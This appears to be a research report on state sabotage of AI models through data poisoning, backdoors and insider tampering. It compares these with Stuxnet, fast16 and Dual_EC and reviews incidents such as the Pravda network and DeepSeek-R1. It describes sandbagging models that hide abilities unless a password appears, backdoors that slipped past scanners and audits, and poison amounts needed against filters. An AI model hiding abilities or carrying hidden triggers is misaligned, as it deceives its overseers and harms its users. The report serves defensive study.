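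Other researchers have found the problem harder. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the assumption that a backdoored model will reveal its poisoned training data, using a backdoor triggered by an obsessive tone about Harry Potter rather than a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor. The test did not use Microsoft's full procedure, which prompts the model differently, and the one relevant text did stand out when the researchers compared the model with another. Starting from a known bad behaviour, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find the situation that triggered it, such as the year being 2028. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

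Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, searched for the trigger in the weights without running the models. The method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, but in none of 16 cases where the attacker had adapted to it. This is one independent researcher's result, but an intelligence service would presumably also study the published scanners before attacking.

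### Audits by teams of researchers

A human team can combine several methods and follow up on anything odd. In 2025 Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic described an exercise in which four teams looked for a hidden objective that their colleagues had trained into a model. Three teams found it. The fourth, which could converse with the model but had no access to its weights or training data, did not.

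*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which investigators did badly against a more determined opponent. The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI ran the exercise. "Sandbagging" means concealing an ability during a test. A red team prepared five versions of a Llama model with 70 billion weights. Two underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and three were harmless. A blue team had 160 hours of working time to identify which were which.

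The blue team classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones as sandbagging. In a second phase, with another 80 hours and permission to train the models further, it got two right, which is slightly worse than chance. The sample is tiny, with only one blue team. The false positives matter as much as the miss, because a government that relied on such an audit might blame a supplier or a foreign state for sabotage that never happened.

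Removal worked better than detection. When the blue team trained a sandbagging model on a single correctly answered question from the relevant test, the model regained its full ability. Harmless models sometimes improved too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. Training on other tasks did not work, so the team had to know which test was affected. A developer that suspects an unknown backdoor does not have the right example to train on.

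Researchers disagree about how much an auditor can learn by questioning a model from the outside. Forethought's January 2026 note suggests that such an audit could probably still catch a secret loyalty. Banerjee and Aarne think it is unlikely to expose either a basic backdoor or a sophisticated loyalty, and recommend examining the weights and training data as well. Audits of this kind missed the loyalties in the models that Lamerton and Roger built, which supports the more pessimistic view, at least for narrow loyalties.

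### Why degradation is easier to notice

General degradation should lower benchmark scores, and a developer could notice even a modest fall. If a model should answer 80 per cent of a 1,000-question test correctly, chance alone would typically move its score by about 1.3 percentage points, so a five-point fall would stand out. A backdoor does not affect the score unless the test contains the trigger. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than 30 billion trillion possible five-token triggers, so a test made of normal questions is unlikely to contain one that works, even if many near misses also set off the backdoor.

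Degraded performance is easier to notice than a backdoor, but it may be no easier to attribute to anyone. Banerjee, in an essay on the same subject as the IAPS report, points out that developers may struggle to trace the source of a decline, and that ordinary mistakes can also spoil a training run. Banerjee adds that some attacks could reduce a model's performance in real use without lowering its benchmark scores.

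### Records, filters and audits as defences

Forethought's note ranks developers by how much of the development process they have secured. Its author suspects that frontier companies currently audit their finished models but cannot reliably prevent someone from replacing a model after the audit. A saboteur with inside access could then substitute an unaudited model instead of poisoning data. If the company blocks such swaps, the saboteur has to corrupt the training and get the corrupted model past the audit. If the company also keeps a tamper-proof record of everything the model trained on, an insider cannot poison the data without leaving a trace. The author expects that audits and protection against swaps will eventually be insufficient without this record.

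Banerjee and Aarne describe what such a record would involve. The developer would keep its data in storage that nobody can overwrite, require several people to approve any change, and log every filter it applies. It would record the address and collection date of each web page. It would also record which model produced any machine-generated text, to help guard against subliminal learning.

A record of the training data doesn't show which documents are poisoned. A document that a foreign agency posted on a public website would be recorded like any other page. But the record would preserve the document and its address as evidence, and investigators could return to it whenever the model misbehaved. Banerjee suggests that a developer could also run all the recorded data through the finished model and watch for bad behaviour, which might reveal both the backdoor and its trigger. This would be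 expensive, and someone would still have to check the model's answers. By a common rule of thumb, processing a token takes about a third of the computation needed to train on it, so one pass would add roughly a third to the computation used for training.

Filters raise the amount of poison an attacker needs. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that an attacker would need 287 million tokens against a filter that catches 99.9 per cent of the poison, but only about 29 million against one that catches 99 per cent. A state could produce either amount, though the larger one gives investigators more to find. Stricter filters also discard more good data, which weakens the developer's model, and they may not stop disguised poison at all. In the *Phantom Transfer* experiments, an AI judge that had been told exactly how the attack worked still failed to remove the poisoned examples.

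Audits before release force the saboteur to choose between reach and secrecy. Banerjee doubts that a backdoor that reacted to all American code would go unnoticed in testing. One that reacted only to an obscure phrase would be much harder to discover, but it would affect only programs that contained the phrase. The saboteur might then have to break into the target's systems to insert the phrase, which is the kind of work the backdoor was supposed to avoid.

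Since any of these checks can fail, Banerjee and Aarne also recommend limiting what a model can do in service and using models from several developers to check one another. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) gives a reason to do this even when the weights are clean. An agent can pick up hidden instructions after release, through its stored memory or an add-on, which a scan of the weights would not find. Restricting the agent's access works in both cases. For example, a model on an isolated network cannot send secrets to a foreign government by itself.

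## What past state sabotage achieved

Writers on AI sabotage look to older cases, mostly operations against nuclear and missile programmes, because laboratory experiments cannot show how much time or influence a state would gain from sabotage. The best documented case is Stuxnet, malware that the United States and Israel used to attack Iranian uranium centrifuges. Most independent analysts think it caused a temporary slowdown at one plant, while Iran's stock of enriched uranium kept growing.

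### How Stuxnet worked

*The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025) recounts the operation's origins, drawing largely on journalists' books. President George W. Bush disliked both of his options, supporting an Israeli airstrike or relying on talks that might fail. The US military suggested a cyber operation instead, and American and Israeli agencies spent several years preparing one against the plant at Natanz. Thousands of centrifuges there enriched uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed.

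The control computers at Natanz had no internet connection. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, explain that Stuxnet would have had to arrive on a removable drive, which an employee may have carried in unknowingly. It looked for a particular Siemens controller and for certain makes of frequency converter, which set the speed of motors. It then alternated between two attacks, about 27 days apart. The first commanded the motors to speed up to 1,410 hertz for 15 minutes. They normally ran at about 1,064 hertz, and the aluminium rotors could survive no more than about 1,400 to 1,432. The second slowed the motors towards 2 hertz for 50 minutes and then restored the normal speed.

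Meanwhile, Stuxnet disabled the warnings meant to alert the staff. According to Aanonsen's sources, the control room's screens showed readings recorded weeks earlier, and the plant's managers concluded that human error was causing the damage. The deception mattered as much as the changes in speed, because an operator who saw the real figures could have shut the machines down.

An earlier, more complex version attacked the rotors through excess pressure. Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2017) contrasts it with the simpler attack on rotor speed that followed, and argues that the attackers had become less careful about secrecy by then. The head of Iran's atomic energy organisation later said the virus had arrived in about the middle of 2009. A security researcher in Belarus announced its discovery in July 2010, so the version that probably did the damage stayed secret for about a year.

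### How much time Stuxnet gained

Iran never published a count of its losses, so Albright and colleagues at the Institute for Science and International Security estimated them from international inspectors' reports. In June 2009, 12 of the 18 groups of centrifuges in one hall at Natanz were enriching uranium. By November only six were, and by the following February Iran had disconnected 11 of the 18. The institute inferred that Iran had replaced about 1,000 broken centrifuges, out of a peak of 8,692.

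Even without sabotage, up to 10 per cent of these centrifuges broke each year. At that rate the whole plant would have lost about 870 in a normal year, so losing 1,000 in a few months was unusual but not extremely so. Albright and colleagues considered Stuxnet a reasonable explanation, but they could not confirm that Natanz used the converters Stuxnet targeted, or rule out that Iran had filled the hall with badly made centrifuges. Later accounts of the attack routinely give the figure of 1,000, often without these reservations.

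Enrichment was affected less than the centrifuges were. The plant's output of low-enriched uranium rose significantly in the same three months, partly because its designers had made broken centrifuges quick to replace. Output then stayed level for many months, well below what the machines should have produced, and Iran had to feed in more gas for each kilogram of product. Albright and colleagues could not say whether Stuxnet caused this inefficiency.

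*Stuxnet*, an article in *Inquiries Journal*, reports a much larger claim by American officials, that the attack set Iran back by 18 months to two years. That estimate depends on a guess about how fast Iran would otherwise have progressed, and the officials had an interest in describing the operation as a success. Iranian officials had an interest in playing down the damage, and President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted to trouble with only a "limited number" of centrifuges.

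In a 2013 article on Stuxnet, the political scientist Jon Lindsay concluded that it had at best slowed Iran's uranium enrichment for a while. The Cato Institute, an American think tank, cites this finding and adds that Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013. Growth alone doesn't disprove a delay, since the stock might have grown faster without Stuxnet, but a two-year delay is hard to find in the record.

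Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, went further and argued that the attack may have helped Iran. According to Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran’s nuclear program* (2013), part of the reasoning was that the worm exposed weaknesses that would otherwise have stayed hidden, and so encouraged Iran to improve its security. That benefit is even harder to measure than the delay, but it suggests that an attacker should count what the victim learns as a drawback, particularly if the attacker might want to use the same method again.

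### How Stuxnet spread, and how Iran responded

Stuxnet had to spread from computer to computer to reach Natanz, which had no internet connection, and it infected many unrelated machines. It did them little physical harm, because its destructive part ran only on its target equipment. But the infections gave security researchers copies to study, and Albright and colleagues worried that hostile countries might adapt the code for use against the United States.

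Aanonsen considers this fear exaggerated, because Stuxnet's developers wrote the destructive code for one plant and attackers learned little new from its method of infection. Copying has nonetheless become easier. *How the mighty have fallen* (Amir, 2026) reports that someone posted a reconstruction of Stuxnet's source code on GitHub, the public code-sharing site, in September 2026.

In the years after the discovery, analysts attributed three large cyberattacks to Iran:

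| Attack | Target | Damage | Suggested motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shamoon, 2012 | Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company | Data destroyed on more than 35,000 computers | Part of Iran's build-up after Stuxnet |
| Ababil, 2012–13 | American banks | Online services interrupted | Stuxnet, or US economic sanctions |
| Sands | The casino company of Sheldon Adelson | Large financial losses | Adelson's public call to bomb Iran |

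The evidence that Iran carried out these attacks to avenge Stuxnet is mixed. The attacks came after Stuxnet, and some scholars describe the one on the banks as a direct response. Others attribute it to the sanctions that were hurting Iran's economy at the time. The attack on Sands had a more immediate cause, which was its owner's remarks. Aanonsen uses these competing explanations to argue that cyberattacks are hard to understand apart from the wider political conflict.

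A more modest claim, that Stuxnet led Iran to invest in cyber weapons it later used for several purposes, has better support. Many analysts hold this view, though Iran had other enemies and other reasons to build such weapons. The distinction may matter little to a state planning sabotage, because within about two years Iran could seriously damage companies in enemy states and their allies, whatever prompted the individual attacks.

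Some writers credit Stuxnet with helping to bring Iran to the negotiations that led to the 2015 nuclear deal, but Natanz was attacked again in later years. Aanonsen lists a 2021 attack, attributed to Israel, that destroyed more centrifuges there, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States attacked Iran openly, with Natanz among the targets. In a later talk at the Hertie School, a German university, Lindsay treated Stuxnet as part of two decades of covert campaigns. On that view, each act of sabotage caused only a temporary delay, and the attacker had to act again to extend it.

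### Fast16 and the corrupted simulations

The malware fast16, which came to light in April 2026, is a closer parallel to AI sabotage. SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026) reports that most of it dates from 2005 and that it made scientific software give wrong answers. Like poisoned training data, it damaged the results of expensive computing but left the machines working.

Fast16 installed itself between a computer's disk and its memory. When a user opened a program, it compared the program's code with 101 patterns and altered whatever matched, leaving almost all software alone. *Fast16*, a follow-up by another security company, Symantec, identified the targets as LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, two programs that engineers use to simulate crashes and explosions.

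Even in those programs, fast16 interfered only once the simulated material reached a density of 30 grams per cubic centimetre, which uranium reaches only when explosives compress it in a nuclear weapon. Someone who used the same program to design a car would never have met the fault. Above that density, fast16 reduced the figures for pressure. One version lowered them gradually, and they would have fallen to 1 per cent of the true value at a density of 60. If the decline was linear, a user who simulated compression to 33 would have seen about 90 per cent of the true pressure, an error that an engineer might blame on a poor assumption.

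Repeating the calculation on an uninfected computer would have exposed the error. Fast16 guarded against this by copying itself to other computers on the same network, so that they would all produce the same wrong answer. It also did not install itself where it found any of 18 common security products.

SentinelOne described fast16 about 20 years after it was written, and found no earlier public account of it. Its main file had been on VirusTotal, a public malware-scanning site, for nearly a decade, but almost none of the site's scanners flagged it.

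How much delay fast16 caused is unknown, but Symantec thinks it would probably have held up the construction of a weapon. The malware had separate instructions for up to ten versions of the simulation software, and its developers seem to have added support for one older version after a newer one. Symantec suggests that the users had gone back to the older version when their results looked wrong, and that the attackers then adapted the malware to it. If so, the victims suspected their software without realising that anyone had tampered with it, and the attackers kept up the operation for years.

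The attacker's identity is less certain than the purpose. The Hacker News' *Pre-Stuxnet Fast16 Malware Tampered with Nuclear Weapons Simulations* (2026) reports that the name "fast16" appears in a file leaked in 2017 with hacking tools from a group that many link to the US National Security Agency (NSA). The file listed programs that the agency's hackers might find on a target's computer, and the instruction for fast16 was to carry on. This suggests that the agency regarded fast16 as friendly, though not necessarily that the NSA wrote it. Schneier (2026), in *Fast16 Malware*, considers it almost certainly the work of a state, probably the United States, and says that the target was Iran. Homeland Security News Wire's *Fast 16 Malware Aimed at Undermining Proliferant State Nuclear Weapons Programs*, by nuclear analysts who worked with Symantec, more cautiously calls Iran a credible target.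 *A “Psychological Warfare” to Show Off Cyber Capabilities*, by the Chinese security company Antiy, treats the disclosure itself as a hostile act, which suggests that even 20-year-old sabotage can add to present suspicion between the United States and China.

### Stolen software, flawed designs and failed missiles

The other precedents are less well documented. In the Farewell operation of the early 1980s, the CIA is said to have tampered with Canadian software it knew the Soviet Union planned to steal. According to Thomas Reed, a former American official who described the operation in a 2004 book, the software later caused an enormous explosion on a Siberian pipeline. The Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, which discusses whether the United States could lawfully sabotage Chinese AI, repeats the pipeline disaster as fact. Lindsay notes that the scholar Thomas Rid found little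 evidence for Reed's story, even though an explosion of that size should have had many witnesses. The story is a weak basis for estimating what sabotage can do. The method is still relevant to AI, since a developer could plant faults in a model it expects a rival to steal.

Banerjee cites Operation Merlin, in which the CIA passed flawed nuclear weapon designs to Iran, but offers no evidence that it delayed the Iranian programme. The journalist James Risen, who made the operation public in 2006, reported that the CIA's courier had spotted a flaw and hinted at it to the Iranians. CIA officers disputed this account. If Risen was right, the operation may have helped Iran, because a believable design has to be mostly sound and a warned recipient could have used the sound parts. An attacker who poisons a few documents in a huge training set doesn't face this problem, because those documents give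 the rival almost nothing of value.

Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, writing for the Lieber Institute, also mention that the United States "possibly" interfered with North Korean missiles. American newspapers reported in 2017 that President Obama had ordered more cyber and electronic attacks on the missile programme three years earlier. Many tests failed in the following years, but new missiles often fail without sabotage, and outsiders could not tell which failures it had caused. By the end of 2017, North Korea had successfully tested missiles of intercontinental range. Any delay was therefore short, and North Korea could overcome its failures without knowing their cause.

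### A backdoor that changed hands

Most of these operations aimed at degradation, but the case of Dual_EC, a method of generating random numbers for encryption, is closer to subversion. NIST included it in a standard in 2006. The following year, two researchers at Microsoft showed that whoever had chosen the method's constants could have kept a secret number that would let them predict its output. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 strengthened the suspicion that the NSA had done this, and NIST then advised against using the method.

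Juniper Networks, an American company, used Dual_EC in its firewalls with a constant of its own. In December 2015 Juniper announced that it had found unauthorised code in the firewalls' software. Cryptographers found that an intruder had replaced the constant in 2012, which allowed anyone who knew the matching secret to read customers' encrypted traffic. The intruder had to change very little, because the design already had room for a hidden key. Many suspect that an American agency introduced this weakness, which left Juniper's customers exposed to someone else for about three years.

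Another party could take over a backdoor in an AI model in much the same way, since it would work for anyone who learned the trigger. The state that planted it would have to keep the trigger secret from other intelligence services as well as from the victim. That state's own companies might also adopt the model, which is a real risk with the freely available Chinese models that developers around the world build on.

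### Centrifuges and training runs

Centrifuges were scarce, and Iran had to make or smuggle the parts for each one, whereas an AI developer can go back to a copy of its model saved earlier in training if something goes wrong. If someone corrupts a 90-day training run on day 30, a developer that notices on day 40 loses about ten days. One that notices on day 85 loses 55, plus however long it takes to find the cause. Even starting the run again from the beginning means a delay of three months, far less than American officials claimed for Stuxnet.

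This example assumes that the developer knows when the damage began. If the poison is in the data, saved copies help only if they predate it. A clean computer would have given the right answer in the case of fast16, but a new training run on poisoned data would reproduce the fault even on a clean computer, so the developer would need different data as well. Banerjee also points out that developers may have the records needed to detect tampering but not look at them, and would not be surprised if those in a hurry skipped the checks.

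Repeating a run also occupies the same chips for the same length of time, so a developer short of chips would have to postpone other work. The contrast with physical equipment may be smaller than it looks, since the plant at Natanz could replace broken centrifuges quickly and kept up its output. In both settings, the longest delays may come from searching for the wrong cause. The managers at Natanz blamed their staff, and the users of the corrupted simulations seem to have blamed a software update.

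Slayton (2017) analysed Stuxnet's costs and benefits in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* and found that attackers lose much of their advantage when they target physical equipment instead of information networks. AI may therefore be an easier target than Natanz was. An AI programme consists largely of data and software, so a saboteur would not need years of rehearsal with captured or copied machines.

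Iran had one main enrichment plant, whereas the United States and China each have several leading AI developers. Spoiling one company's model would leave its domestic competitors unharmed, and the government could turn to them. An attacker would have to corrupt several programmes at once, or something they all use, such as a public dataset, which the attacker's own developers might use too.

The United States also has a smaller power advantage over China than it had over Iran. Lindsay concluded from Stuxnet that cyber operations slightly increase the power of strong states over weaker ones. But even Iran, a far weaker state than the United States, found ways to hurt American companies, and China could do a great deal more harm.

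Small Wars Journal's *When AI Turns Against the Machine* (2026) proposes another precedent, Russia's cyberattack on the Ukrainian power grid in October 2022, which coincided with a missile strike. The attack was meant to cause disruption at a chosen time, as a wartime backdoor in a model would be. But the Russian hackers were inside the grid's control systems and could act at will. Someone who poisons training data has to prepare the effect months in advance, and the rival may have replaced the model by the time it is needed.

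### The operations nobody has found

Banerjee could name few successful cases besides Stuxnet and Merlin, and suspects that the best operations never become public. Victims do not like to admit being fooled, and attackers have no reason to boast. Fast16, the case that most resembles AI sabotage, lends this some support. It would still be missing from the record if researchers had not followed up an odd file, and anyone who reviewed the history before 2026 would have missed it.

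However, some of the missing cases may be failures. An operation that accomplished nothing is just as unlikely to come to light as a successful one, because the victim has no damage to investigate and the attacker has a failure to hide. The public record therefore can't show whether undiscovered operations mostly succeeded or mostly failed. It is also skewed towards the United States and its allies, whose journalists, former officials and leaked documents supplied much of what outsiders know. The scarcity of known Chinese sabotage of foreign technology is therefore poor evidence that China has not attempted it.

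## Recorded tampering with AI training and models

As of October 2026, there is no publicly confirmed case of one state poisoning another's frontier model. The known incidents are of other kinds. Pro-Russian websites have got false claims into chatbots' answers, mostly through web searches. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, accused an intern of disrupting its model training. Researchers have reported odd behaviour in DeepSeek's R1 model, but they have not shown that a government planted it.

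### The Pravda network

A website can affect a chatbot through training or through search. If a developer trains a model on the site's pages, the pages may change the model's weights, and only this counts as data poisoning as defined here. Many chatbots also search the web while answering a question. A false article found this way affects the answer but doesn't change the model, and the developer can prevent this by blocking the site.

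The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed the network in February 2024 and traced it to TigerWeb, a web company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The link to TigerWeb shows that the operator is Russian, but not that the Russian government gave the orders.

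The evidence that the network is aimed at AI is circumstantial. The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit that studies disinformation, estimated that the sites published about 3.6 million articles a year. Hardly anyone read them. One English-language site averaged 955 visitors a month, according to *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025), an audit for NewsGuard, which rates news sites. The American Sunlight Project inferred that the intended audience was software and called the tactic "LLM grooming". Its researchers wrote only of a "potential intent" in *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Mass publishing is also cheap, and a contractor might do it simply to impress whoever is paying.

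Evidence of intent is clearer for another Russian organisation, the Social Design Agency, which is under American, British and EU sanctions for spreading disinformation. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes 73 leaked files from the agency, including plans for fake reference sites modelled on Wikipedia. A plan for Germany proposed 200,000 web pages and set a monthly target of "training" six AI platforms with edited articles. An outside agency cannot train a commercial model directly, so its staff presumably hoped that the platforms would pick up the articles. Most of the files carry no agency logo, but European officials and researchers consider them genuine, and Baker and Bengani confirmed from internet records that 42 of the websites shown in them had existed. The files do not show whether the plans worked.

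### Why the audits disagree

Sadeghi and Blachez tried to measure the Pravda network's effect by testing ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims it had spread, including one that President Zelensky had banned Donald Trump's social media platform. For each claim they wrote a neutral question, a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and a request designed to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.55 per cent repeated the claim, 48.22 per cent refuted it and 18.22 per cent did neither.

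That makes about 151 answers that repeated a false claim. But only 56 answers linked to a false story on a Pravda site. Sadeghi and Blachez note that chatbots sometimes cited such stories while refuting them. Many of the other false answers may have come from elsewhere, since the network copies its material from other sources.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues found a much smaller effect in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), published in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. On one day in April 2025 they put 13 questions to four chatbots, using four separate sessions per chatbot in both Manchester and Bern. Five questions came from NewsGuard's audit, five concerned obscure claims in Pravda stories, and three concerned well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine. Only 21 of the 416 answers, or 5 per cent, supported a false claim. Pravda sites were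 cited in 34 answers, but only four of these used the site to support a false claim.

None of the 34 citations appeared in answers about the well-known claims. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that chatbots cite Pravda sites when they can find nothing better because reputable sources hardly cover the topic, a gap researchers call a data void. They argue that if grooming had succeeded, the citations would have appeared across all kinds of questions. They also criticise NewsGuard for relying on obscure prompts meant to evade safety filters and for not publishing the full set.

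This explanation doesn't rule out manipulation, because someone could fill a data void on purpose. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge this, but they would expect such a campaign to focus on niche topics, whereas the Pravda sites copy almost everything. Copying that broadly will still fill many voids by accident, and the user gets the same false answer. The study was also small, and 28 of the 34 citations came from one chatbot, Microsoft's Copilot.

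Two later audits suggest that the choice of questions explains much of the disagreement. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), the British think tank Demos examined answers about claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian outlet under EU sanctions. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index deliberately chose topics with little or no mainstream coverage.

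| Audit | Subject of the questions | Answers | Share that supported or repeated the claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025 | False claims spread by Pravda sites | 450 | 34 per cent |
| Alyukov and colleagues, 2025 | Well-known and obscure false claims | 416 | 5 per cent |
| Demos, 2026 | Claims from one sanctioned outlet | 3,000 | About 17 per cent |
| GDI, 2026 | Contested or false claims in data voids | 256 | About 70 per cent |

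The audits also used different chatbots and different definitions of a bad answer, so the table does not show a trend over time. The high figure from GDI fits the idea that chatbots are most vulnerable where good sources are missing. The number of articles seems to matter less. The German broadcaster NDR counted more than 800,000 articles on the network's German site, but chatbots cited the network in answer to only two of NDR's 30 questions, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*.

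### What reached the training data

Most of the chatbots in these audits could search the web, so the results are weak evidence of what the models had learned in training. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, searched Common Crawl's web archive for the network's articles. In November 2024 the archive held 37 articles from the network's English-language site, and a year later it held about 40,000.

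At 1,000 tokens each, 40,000 articles would make up only 0.0004 per cent of a training set of 10 trillion tokens. Zhang and colleagues used 250 times that share to plant false beliefs. But their poison had to outweigh plenty of correct text on the same subjects, whereas little else may have been written about an invented scandal in Kyiv.

A developer may also filter the articles out. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which documents an open model for European languages, describes removing Pravda sites from the training data. The model's developers knew of no earlier model for which anyone had filtered out Russian state propaganda in this way. A simple block on Pravda sites can miss Pravda material quoted on other sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) had raised this concern about Wikipedia, which developers value as training data.

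DFRLab tested whether propaganda had got past the filters by giving Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening sentence of a known article and letting the model continue. The model reproduced, almost word for word, an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. The model reproduced nothing from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. DFRLab could not properly test the Pravda network because the model's training data ended in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles.

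A Chinese influence operation called Glassbridge failed because Common Crawl's archive saved most of its pages without their text, which loads through a script that the crawler does not run. The archive did save the text of press releases on the same sites, and the Llama model could reproduce one of them.

The evidence supports the claim that state propaganda has entered at least one language model's training data. It does not support DFRLab's stronger conclusion that someone has already compromised the training data of language models. A model that can recite an RT article will not necessarily endorse it when a user asks about Ukraine. RT also writes for human readers, so the article's presence in the training data does not show that anyone meant to change a model.

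### Pliny and DeepSeek-R1

Banerjee and Aarne cite a different case as proof that attacks on AI integrity are already happening. They write that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator backdoored DeepSeek-R1 by placing malicious text in public code repositories that the model trained on. Their source is a blog post that Pliny co-wrote, *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025).

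Pliny the Liberator had published jailbreaks, prompts that make models ignore their safety rules, for more than 25 models. R1 dropped its restrictions when a user asked it to look into Pliny's work and follow the example. The request worked without an internet connection, so Figueroa and Pliny inferred that R1 had learned the jailbreaks in training.

The inference is plausible, because the collection was public and popular. But Figueroa and Pliny had no access to DeepSeek's training data, and they did not report trying the same request with someone else's name. R1 was also easy to jailbreak by ordinary means, so Pliny's text may have made little difference. Cisco, an American network company, reported around the same time that R1 had failed to block any of 50 harmful prompts.

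It is also unclear whether Pliny set out to poison R1. People publish jailbreaks so that others can use them, and the text must have been online before R1's release in January 2025. Pliny claimed to have planted text in advance for an attack on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max, but according to The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics*, that attack worked through the model's search tool. Banerjee and Aarne present a reasonable suspicion about R1 as an established fact. If the suspicion is correct, the case is still important, because one person's public text would have changed the behaviour of a leading Chinese model.

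### Activists who poison web data

Some people poison web data openly, as a protest. In January 2024 researchers at the University of Chicago released Nightshade, a tool that lets artists alter their images so that a model trained on them learns to confuse one kind of object with another. Some website owners run programs that feed AI crawlers endless nonsense. In January 2026 The Register, a technology news site, reported on Poison Fountain, an anonymous group that gives website owners faulty code to serve to crawlers and says it wants to damage AI systems. Nightshade worked in its developers' own experiments, but there is no public evidence that any of these campaigns has harmed a frontier model.

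Activists' poisoning campaigns could give a state cover. A developer that found faulty code in its training data would suspect activists first, and an intelligence service could imitate their material or contribute to an anonymous campaign. This cover would work better for degrading a model than for planting a backdoor. Activists want models to fail in general, so a backdoor that gave one country's hackers access to another's networks would still point to a government. A government could also mistakenly blame a foreign state for poison that came from a protester.

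### The ByteDance intern

The clearest recorded case of degradation involved an insider. In October 2024 ByteDance confirmed it had dismissed an intern that August for maliciously interfering with the training of a research model. The company denied online rumours that the sabotage had affected more than 8,000 chips and cost tens of millions of dollars, and said its commercial products and large language models were unaffected. In November, Chinese media reported that ByteDance was suing the former intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. If that sum reflects the company's losses, they were far smaller than the rumours suggested, though ByteDance had reason to play down the damage.

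There was no sign that a foreign state was involved. Chinese press reports suggested that the intern was unhappy about how the team shared out computing resources. ByteDance published few technical details, so outsiders cannot tell how the interference worked or how long it went unnoticed.

The case gives some support to Banerjee and Aarne's view that an insider could slow down a developer's training. If the accusation is true, a junior employee with ordinary access disrupted the work of one of China's largest technology companies. A foreign intelligence service could try to recruit someone in a similar position. But ByteDance discovered the disruption and identified a suspect, and an agent trying to delay a major programme for a year would have to go undetected for much longer than the suspect did.

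### Insecure code from DeepSeek

In November 2025 CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek's R1 wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned subjects that the Chinese government considers politically sensitive. CrowdStrike, an American security company, has a commercial interest in drawing attention to such risks. Its researchers ran the openly available model themselves, so filters on DeepSeek's own service could not have caused the effect. They gave the model coding tasks with and without irrelevant political details. The programs had serious security flaws in 19 per cent of cases without those details, and in 27.2 per cent when the prompt placed the customer's industrial control system in Tibet. The model refused to write code in 45 per cent of cases when the prompt mentioned Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans.

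The Ukrainian Week's *Data poisoning* (2025) presents these results as part of a Chinese campaign of data poisoning. It also reports the researchers' suggestion that the flaws may be an unintended side effect of censorship. Chinese law requires AI models to follow "core socialist values", and training R1 to meet that requirement may have taught it to associate certain words with something bad, which then affected its code.

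The pattern does not look much like a planted backdoor. The simple backdoor Lamerton and Roger built worked almost every time, whereas mentioning Tibet added about eight flawed programs in every hundred. The flaws CrowdStrike described were also several kinds of common mistake, such as missing authentication, so an attacker would not know in advance which one to exploit.

However, a careful saboteur might choose a low rate. In the attack that Banerjee and Aarne imagine, the coding model adds so few flaws that they stay within the normal range. Chinese hackers have also long targeted Tibetan and Uyghur groups, so weak code for those groups would suit them. CrowdStrike's results neither establish nor rule out deliberate sabotage. To establish it, investigators would need DeepSeek's training records or evidence that hackers had used the flaws. Even then, a Chinese supplier would have harmed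 its own users, which is different from poisoning an American model.

### What the record supports

To confirm that a state had poisoned a rival's model, investigators would have to show that the poison was in the training data, that it changed the model's behaviour, and that the state had put it there. None of these cases meets all three conditions. The Pravda network has a known Russian operator, but nobody has shown that the network changed a model through training. Pliny certainly wrote the jailbreaks, but only DeepSeek could check whether R1 trained on them. CrowdStrike measured a change in behaviour but could not identify its cause. The American and Chinese allegations of 2026, about altered answers to suspected distillers and a backdoor in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, are not confirmed cases either.

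Lists of data-poisoning incidents can make state sabotage seem better documented than it is. Hershkovitz illustrates the threat with four cases, but only the Pravda network has a link to a state. In another, internet users taught Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, to produce offensive messages in 2016. The other two came from research on web datasets and on a model for prescribing the drug warfarin. The Ukrainian Week also cites a survey in which 26 per cent of American and British organisations had supposedly faced data poisoning. Such surveys depend on companies recognising an attack that even specialists find hard to detect.

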